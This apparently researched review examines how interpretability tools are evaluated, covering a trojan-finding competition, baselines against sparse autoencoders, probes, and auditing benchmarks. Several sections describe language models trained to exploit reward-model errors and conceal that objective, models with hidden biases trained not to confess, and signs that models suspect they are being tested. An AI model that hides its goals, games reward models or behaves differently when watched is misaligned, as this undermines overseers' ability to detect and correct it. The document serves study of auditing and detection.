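*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes a competition for outside teams that ran from September 2023 to March 2024. Entrants could try to beat the 49% record on the 12 known trojans, or use any method to find the triggers of four secret ones. Jieun Yun's team set a new record with a modified version of the generator method.

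The secret triggers were a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. Yun's team and Angus Nicolson, working alone, each found all four. Two other entries found three, and an entry that used SNAFUE found only the spoon. Casper and colleagues concluded from both studies that people could now find patch and natural-feature trojans with these tools. Style trojans remained hard to find, either because the tools were too weak or because people could not recognise such triggers.

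Nicolson's method, TextCAVs, translates each word in a list into a direction in the network's activations and measures how strongly moving in that direction affects a given class. Nicolson then ran the same analysis on a clean network and kept the words that mattered only to the trojaned one. Yun's team also used differences between the trojaned network and a clean one, so both perfect scores depended partly on having a clean network for comparison. An investigator may have one if somebody tampered with a model late in training, but no clean version exists if the fault arose in ordinary training.

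### What a planted fault can show

When researchers plant faults in a model, they know what a correct explanation should identify, which they usually don't know otherwise. They can also count the faults that a method misses, whereas with natural faults nobody knows how many were overlooked.

A planted fault is probably easier to find than a natural one. Casper and colleagues point out that planting a trojan tends to create an unusually strong link between trigger and response. They also chose triggers that the public would recognise, and people picked from eight options instead of having to name the trigger unaided. The methods were also given the wrong output to look for, such as "bullfrog", whereas someone auditing a new model may not know which of its outputs to worry about. Success on this benchmark is therefore a minimum requirement, and the competition report calls it a "basic sanity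 check". Failure is harder to interpret because a tool that fails may still be good at some other job.

The same paper includes some evidence on natural faults. The researchers used SNAFUE on an ordinary image classifier and found, for example, that adding a cat to a picture could make the network mistake a photocopier for a printer. SNAFUE also reproduced all nine successful attacks of this kind that they knew of in earlier work on such classifiers, without human help. It did much worse when they looked for patches to make the network mistake clothing for traffic objects, such as a fire engine or a street sign. Only one of 1,000 natural patches worked on at least half of the clothing pictures. These tools can find real faults, but mostly confusions between similar things.

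### Small networks, human labour and single tools

EIS III makes three further complaints more briefly. One is that many studies use very small networks, which have few practical uses and which engineers could often replace with a simpler kind of model. Casper accepts small experiments as a first step if there is a realistic path to larger ones. In 2026, Orgad and colleagues still listed oversimplified set-ups among the field's problems and noted that many mechanistic studies examine a language model's choice of a single next word.

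Casper also thinks that interpretability relies too much on human effort, and would like people to screen explanations rather than produce them. The trojan benchmark shows why reducing that effort was difficult in 2023. Its evaluation used 1,000 participants, and replacing them with CLIP, a model that matches images with text, made the results worse and less consistent.

Casper also objects that researchers study tools one at a time. He points out that image recognition improved in the 2010s through a combination of several advances, and that all nine methods together did best on his benchmark. The benchmark result is weak support, because the combination scored 49% and the best single method 47%, which is not a statistically significant difference. The scores on individual trojans are better evidence that the tools complement one another. On the fork trojan, 98% of people chose the right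 answer using robust feature-level adversaries, but only 1% did using the closely related generator version. On the donut trojan, the generator version did better, by 86% to 61%. Using the best method for each trojan would have given an average of about 72%, although that figure is inflated because the methods are chosen after seeing the results. Showing people all nine methods at once still loses much of the benefit of combining them.

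### Missing tests or missing foundations

In May 2026, Orgad and colleagues made a similar criticism, arguing that the field lacks "not new methods, but evaluation criteria" and citing Casper on the harm that weak evaluation does. They propose judging research by its actionability, meaning how far its findings enable decisions and interventions outside interpretability. They rate a paper on how precisely it specifies an action and how well it shows that the action works. Their criteria for changing a model resemble the last step of the dog-neuron example. An intervention should have the predicted effect, leave unrelated behaviour unchanged, work in other settings and beat ordinary alternatives.

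They also say the problem has lasted because conferences accept papers for a novel method without any demonstration of its use, and because reviewers may dismiss practical work as "merely engineering". At a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of submissions were flagged by at least one reviewer as not actionable enough. This is suggestive at most, since one reviewer's complaint was enough for a paper to count and most papers drew none.

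David Bau, a computer scientist, has defended curiosity-driven research, arguing that nobody yet knows which techniques will prove useful. Orgad and colleagues reply that they want actionability to be a standard for research, but do not expect every paper to meet it immediately. Casper makes almost the same concession about exploratory work.

Moshkovitz and colleagues offer a rival diagnosis in a July 2026 position paper, co-written with Cynthia Rudin, one of the critics on Casper's reading list. They argue that the field invented methods before deciding what an explanation is, what properties it needs and whom it should serve. Without those decisions, more testing may not help. For instance, several tests of whether a saliency map is faithful measure different things, so a method can pass one and fail another. A faithful map can also be useless, as when it highlights a lesion that the radiologist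 has already found but doesn't show the risk or what to do next.

They also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used such methods. Fifteen said they did not know how to check the quality of an explanation, and eight had either assumed faithfulness or not tested it. Yet 26 said the methods had helped them significantly or moderately. This is some evidence against Casper's claim that practitioners hardly use these tools. But satisfied users may have been more likely to respond, and people who cannot check an explanation may be wrong about how much it helped.

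Like Casper, Moshkovitz and colleagues want researchers to test explanations on specific tasks. They would use automatic scores only after showing that the scores predict how well people do the task. They disagree with Casper mainly over whether definitions have to come first. They consider the objection that deep learning made progress before it had much theory, and answer that it had a clear measure of success in predictive accuracy, which explanations lack. This answer also supports Casper, since it suggests that a good benchmark could let the field advance before anyone agrees on definitions. Their better argument is that every benchmark assumes a particular user. A method that helps people pick out a fork from eight options may not help a doctor deciding whether to trust a diagnosis.

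## Whether interpretability beats simpler methods

A tool can pass a demanding test and still be a poor choice if a simpler method would have solved the problem. In *EIS II*, Casper illustrates his call for one common scale with a parable based on a real failure. In 2015 users discovered that Google's image-recognition software often labelled black people as gorillas. In the parable, Alice, an expert in mechanistic interpretability, identifies neurons and weights that seem to process human and gorilla faces, and publishes five types of evidence for her account. When another researcher edits the model based on that account, it starts labelling many gorillas as humans. Bob, who knows nothing about neural networks, notices a striking lack of black people in the training data. He suggests making the data more representative and retraining the model, which mostly fixes the problem.

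Casper chose the ending, so the parable shows how a simple method could do better but not how often one does. He accepts that some problems may need complicated methods and that Alice's work might lead to something later, but he doesn't think she should get extra credit for looking inside the network. A reader added that Google's actual remedy, at least as of 2018, was to stop the software labelling anything as a gorilla. This was even simpler, but it hid the fault instead of correcting it, so people also need to agree on what the common scale should measure.

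### What a fair comparison requires

A demonstration shows how often people succeed with a tool, but to tell whether the tool helped, researchers also need to know how often people succeed without it. In AuditBench, for example, an AI agent that could only chat with the models it was investigating identified one planted behaviour, an excessive concern for animal welfare, in 60 of 64 runs. If researchers had given the agent an SAE and reported the same 94% success rate, the result would have looked impressive even though the SAE had contributed nothing.

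A fair comparison also gives both methods the same data and labels, similar amounts of computing and human time, and equally careful tuning. If researchers spend a month tuning a new method and run the old one on its default settings, the new method may do better only because of the tuning. It can be difficult to decide how much computing to count for each method. For instance, training an SAE takes much more computing than training a probe, but researchers can reuse the SAE for many tasks.

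When Casper complained in *EIS XIII* about missing baselines, critics had been asking for competitive results on practical tasks for most of a decade. Researchers have since run many of the missing comparisons.

### Steering language models

Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues introduced AxBench in 2025 to compare ways of steering a language model. The model has to follow an instruction, such as writing a poem, while including a concept, such as baseball. Another AI model rates the response from 0 to 2 on fluency, on following the instruction and on including the concept. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is zero if any rating is zero, so a model that repeats "baseball" and writes no poem scores zero. Prompting, which means telling the model to include the concept, did best, and finetuning also beat SAEs.

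An SAE represents an activation *x* as a sum of fixed directions *d*, each multiplied by the strength *z* of one feature, plus a constant and an error. To steer with feature *f*, researchers set its strength to a chosen value α and leave everything else unchanged. The new activation is *x* + (α − *z_f*)*d_f*, so the edit moves *x* only along *d_f*. This works only if that direction affects the output as intended and the feature's label correctly describes the effect.

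In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue that poor labels explain much of the AxBench result. AxBench used labels generated by language models. Jørgensen and Hansen instead matched features to the tags people had given posts on 11 Stack Exchange forums, and kept the 50 best matches. They also chose a separate steering strength for each feature. On several forums, SAEs then scored about as well as AxBench's reference result for LoRA, a form of finetuning that trains a small set of added weights, but prompting still scored higher.

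This comparison is uneven because the LoRA score came from AxBench's own concepts, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen tested SAEs on concepts for which they had already found a good feature. Prompting also scored higher on the new concepts, which suggests that they were easier. Jørgensen and Hansen reply that SAEs nearly caught up with prompting on the concept rating, so easier concepts cannot explain the whole improvement. They make a good case that AxBench underestimated SAEs, but a weaker one that SAEs match LoRA. Their method also needs labelled data, so it loses one of the main attractions of SAEs, which is training without labels.

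Jørgensen and Hansen suggest that prompting can seem an unfair baseline because developers train these models to follow instructions. That doesn't matter to an engineer, who benefits from the training without having to do it. They also describe steering as "controlled damage" to the model, which makes it less useful in production. They consider it more useful for research, because if strengthening a supposed baseball feature makes the model write about baseball, that is causal evidence that the label is right.

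### Detecting concepts with probes

SAEs have also struggled to beat simpler ways of detecting what a model represents. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues compared probes trained on SAE features with ordinary probes trained on raw activations, using 113 datasets. They chose difficult conditions in which they expected SAEs to help: few examples, unbalanced classes, incorrect labels, or test data that differed from the training data. The SAE probes won on some datasets, but across so many, even a method with no advantage would win some by chance. The researchers therefore added SAE probes to a set of ordinary methods and picked the most promising method for each dataset, but this did not consistently improve the results.

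Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a similar result in March 2025, when they tried to detect harmful intent in users' requests. Ordinary probes did better than probes built on SAE features, including on kinds of requests not in the training data, and the team gave SAE research lower priority as a result. In both studies, the baseline that did better also read the model's activations, so the results are evidence against using SAEs for this task but not against looking inside the model.

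### Finding hidden behaviour

Auditing seems a more natural use for interpretability, because a model that hides something may not reveal it when asked. For its 2025 auditing game, Anthropic trained a model on invented documents describing 52 errors supposedly made by reward models, the programs that score a chatbot's answers during training. One error was overrating recipes that contain chocolate. The researchers trained the model to exploit 47 of the errors, and it also exploited the other five. They concluded that it had acquired a general objective of getting high scores from reward models. They also trained it not to disclose this objective.

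The three teams that identified the objective all had access to the model's internals and its training data, while the fourth could only send the model messages. So the game doesn't show how much the internals helped and how much the data did, although Anthropic considered access to the data crucial. The winners' breakthrough was finding the few training documents about reward models. A single researcher on the fastest team found them in 90 minutes with an SAE, by giving the model a sentence about an AI with "potentially concerning behaviors" and looking through the features that became active.

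This astonished the researchers at first, but then they tried a baseline. They used the same sentence as the query in a semantic search, which ranks documents by how close they are to the query in meaning, and it found the revealing documents equally well. Without that check, the fastest win would have looked like strong evidence for SAEs.

They also found a case where the search fails. Searching the training data for a suspicious omelette recipe with chocolate in it returns only more recipes. But when the model writes such a recipe, some of its active SAE features are about reward-model errors. By switching these features on and off, the researchers showed that they contributed to the model adding chocolate. This is an advantage over the search, but the researchers already knew the answer when they found this case.

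AuditBench allows many more comparisons. Sheshadri and colleagues gave an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 one extra tool at a time, ran it 16 times on each of the 56 models, and let it make ten guesses per run. The tools included several black-box methods, which use only a model's inputs and outputs. With prefilling, the agent chooses the first words of the model's answer. With user sampling, it has the model write the user's next message, and with text completion, continue plain text outside the chat format. In "scaffolded" versions, another AI model writes many varied prompts and returns all the results to the agent.

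| Tool added to ordinary chat | Hidden behaviour identified |
|---|---|
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| The same three tools without scaffolding | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing tool | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The five tools that read or alter activations helped only on some models. On the easiest group, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with stronger training against confessing, the agent's success rate was 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points lower with these tools than with chat alone. Honesty steering did particularly badly because models often confessed to faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time investigating these false confessions.

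One case shows how a missing baseline can make SAEs look like a clear success when other methods work better. On a model with a hidden bias against AI regulation, the agent succeeded in one of 16 runs with chat alone and eight with an SAE. It succeeded in 15 runs with scaffolded prefilling, 15 with scaffolded text completion, and 14 with an activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

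The black-box tools won partly because of the scaffolding, since without it they were no better than chat. Sheshadri and colleagues also worked on filtering the output of the SAEs and activation oracles, but they think better scaffolding could still improve results. Sometimes a tool provided the right evidence and the agent failed to use it. For example, an SAE showed features about competitive programming in a model that cheats on coding tests, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code. By the engineer's standard this is still a failure, although a more capable agent might have succeeded.

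### Behaviours that nobody planted

Planted behaviours may make interpretability tools look better than they are. Narrow training often leaves an unusual concept active in the model even when nothing in the prompt mentions it, so an investigator can look for whatever seems out of place. With natural behaviours, the cause is usually something in the prompt. For example, Karvonen and colleagues found that Google's Gemma model misread a short piece of code that picks a random number. It did so in 26 of 30 responses when the code's inputs were named "max" and "min", but in only one of 30 when they were named "a" and "b".

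In their test of interpretability tools, an agent had to estimate the probability that an edit to the prompt would change a target model's behaviour. Edits that changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points counted as real causes, and edits that changed it by at most 15 did not. Other agents could also send up to five requests to an SAE, an activation oracle or a natural-language autoencoder (NLA), which translates activations into text. Agents with these tools did no better than agents without them, for either of the two target models or any of the three families of predicting agent. An overnight automated search for better prompts and settings did not help either.

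The tools usually described both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but rarely the connection between them. Of the claims where the edit changed the behaviour, an NLA explicitly stated the cause in only 0.6%.

The result is fairly severe because the test measures understanding more than engineering. If a tool explains why a model did something, its user should be better at predicting what the model will do when the supposed cause is removed. But the agents could only read activations. Karvonen and colleagues excluded steering and similar interventions because these come close to running the experiment itself. Nobody knows how well a perfect explanation would do on this test, and methods that analyse a model's weights might find connections that these tools missed.

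### Where looking inside has helped

Casper's best candidate for useful engineering is the AlphaZero study, in which Lisa Schut and colleagues taught the chess concepts to four grandmasters using positions that illustrated each one. The grandmasters became better at solving such positions. Casper was impressed because the study helped experts improve at something they cared about, which might have been hard to do any other way. His judgement is reasonable, but a stronger test would compare the lessons with spending the same time studying AlphaZero's games in the ordinary way.

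Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) provide more direct evidence. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes training two copies of a language model together. One turns an activation into a text description, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from the text alone. Training rewards descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions. This doesn't guarantee that the descriptions are true, and they sometimes mention details that are not in the conversation.

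The researchers then had an AI agent investigate the model from the auditing game without access to its training data. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the agent found the hidden objective in 12 to 15% of runs with an NLA and in less than 3% without one, even when it had other interpretability tools. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also let the agent search the pretraining documents, search alone did well and the NLA added nothing. NLAs therefore helped most when the simpler method was unavailable, which could happen in practice if no particular documents caused the fault. The success rate is still low, and Anthropic developed both the tool and the test.

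Anthropic used NLAs in its pre-release safety assessments of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or other languages, and the NLA's descriptions led researchers to faulty training data. Researchers also used NLAs to look for signs that a model suspects it is being tested without saying so. Anthropic reports such signs on 26% of problems in a popular coding benchmark and in less than 1% of ordinary conversations.

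Nobody can check the 26% directly, because there is no independent record of what the model represents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues showed that the measure generally falls when they make a test more realistic and rises when they steer the model towards suspicion, which suggests that it tracks something real. They acknowledge that asking the model afterwards might also work, but point out that it could answer dishonestly or realise only when asked that the conversation was a test.

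The case studies are weaker evidence that the tools were necessary. Karvonen and colleagues examined the four meant to show that NLAs generate useful hypotheses, and found that Claude Opus could guess each hypothesis from a description of the behaviour alone. They add in their summary that most case studies in Anthropic's system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models, include no comparison with just reading the transcript. They still think the tools can be valuable, but recommend treating causal claims based on them as suggestive.

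Probes have a better claim to everyday usefulness. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), Google DeepMind researchers compared probes for detecting attempts to misuse a model for cyberattacks with a standard alternative, a language model instructed to classify each request. The best approach used both, because probes need so little compute that they can screen requests first and leave only some for the language model to examine. Google has since used such probes in publicly available versions of Gemini. This meets Casper's demand for a competitive tool, although researchers learn very little about how the model works when a probe flags a request.

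### Replies to the demand for baselines

One reply is that young technologies deserve patience. A reader of *EIS II* pointed out that early electric cars were worse than petrol cars in every respect except their promise, and that people judged them separately until they improved. In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a sceptic of the field grants that methods can start far from useful and slowly become powerful. This is a good reason to keep funding research that loses to a baseline, but not to leave the baseline out. Engineers could tell whether electric cars were catching up by comparing their range and price with those of petrol cars.

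Another reply is that researchers must remove certain obstacles before they can build useful tools. Nanda's example was superposition, which another reader of Casper's opening post said almost entirely prevented the usual approach of treating each feature as a direction. The argument was plausible in 2023, and SAEs have since provided a partial test. Researchers built them largely to deal with superposition, but the features SAEs find have mostly failed to beat simpler methods. Defenders can answer that SAEs solve the problem only imperfectly, but they should then say what a better solution would make possible, so that people can tell whether the next attempt succeeds.

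The hardest reply to test is that understanding has value that benchmark scores don't measure. Commenting on Charbel-Raphaël's critique, Richard Ngo compared the demand for applications to asking Galileo to justify astronomy by its practical uses. Insights can also help indirectly. Christopher Potts, a Stanford researcher who co-wrote AxBench, suggested to Casper that interpretability had inspired a competitive finetuning method that changes a model's activations instead of its weights. Casper found the point useful but not fully convincing, because the method drew on general ideas from interpretability rather than specific discoveries about a network. A benchmark that compares finished tools would not measure that kind of influence.

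Potts has also defended the field more broadly. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts 2025) describes rapid innovation and a growing number of successes, alongside reactions that range from scepticism to dismissal. *Methodological disaster zone*, a page on his website, compares interpretability with post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into an assistant. Post-training researchers also learned that some apparent breakthroughs came from contaminated data or added little to the original model, but they carried on without declaring a crisis. The comparison is a fair objection to judging the whole field by the SAE results. It also supports using baselines, since researchers could only discover that a method added little by comparing it with the original model.

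Google DeepMind's team has moved closer to Casper's position. In July 2025 Nanda, who leads the team, said on Robert Wiblin's podcast that he no longer hoped to reverse-engineer models completely and now saw mechanistic interpretability as one useful tool among many. He had gone from expecting a "low chance of incredibly big deal" to a "high chance of medium big deal". He later set out this approach as a "pragmatic vision", while Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher, defended an "ambitious" one. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* describes the two sides as working on measurable safety tasks and seeking a complete understanding of networks from the bottom up, and argues that each has missed something.

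The pragmatic approach could lead researchers to choose the methods that work best on today's models and neglect work that would matter once models are better at hiding their behaviour. AuditBench gives some reason to take this risk seriously. On the hardest group of models, which had learned their behaviour from example conversations and received the stronger training against confessing, the advantage of the black-box tools largely disappeared. But no tool, including the interpretability tools, beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points on these models.
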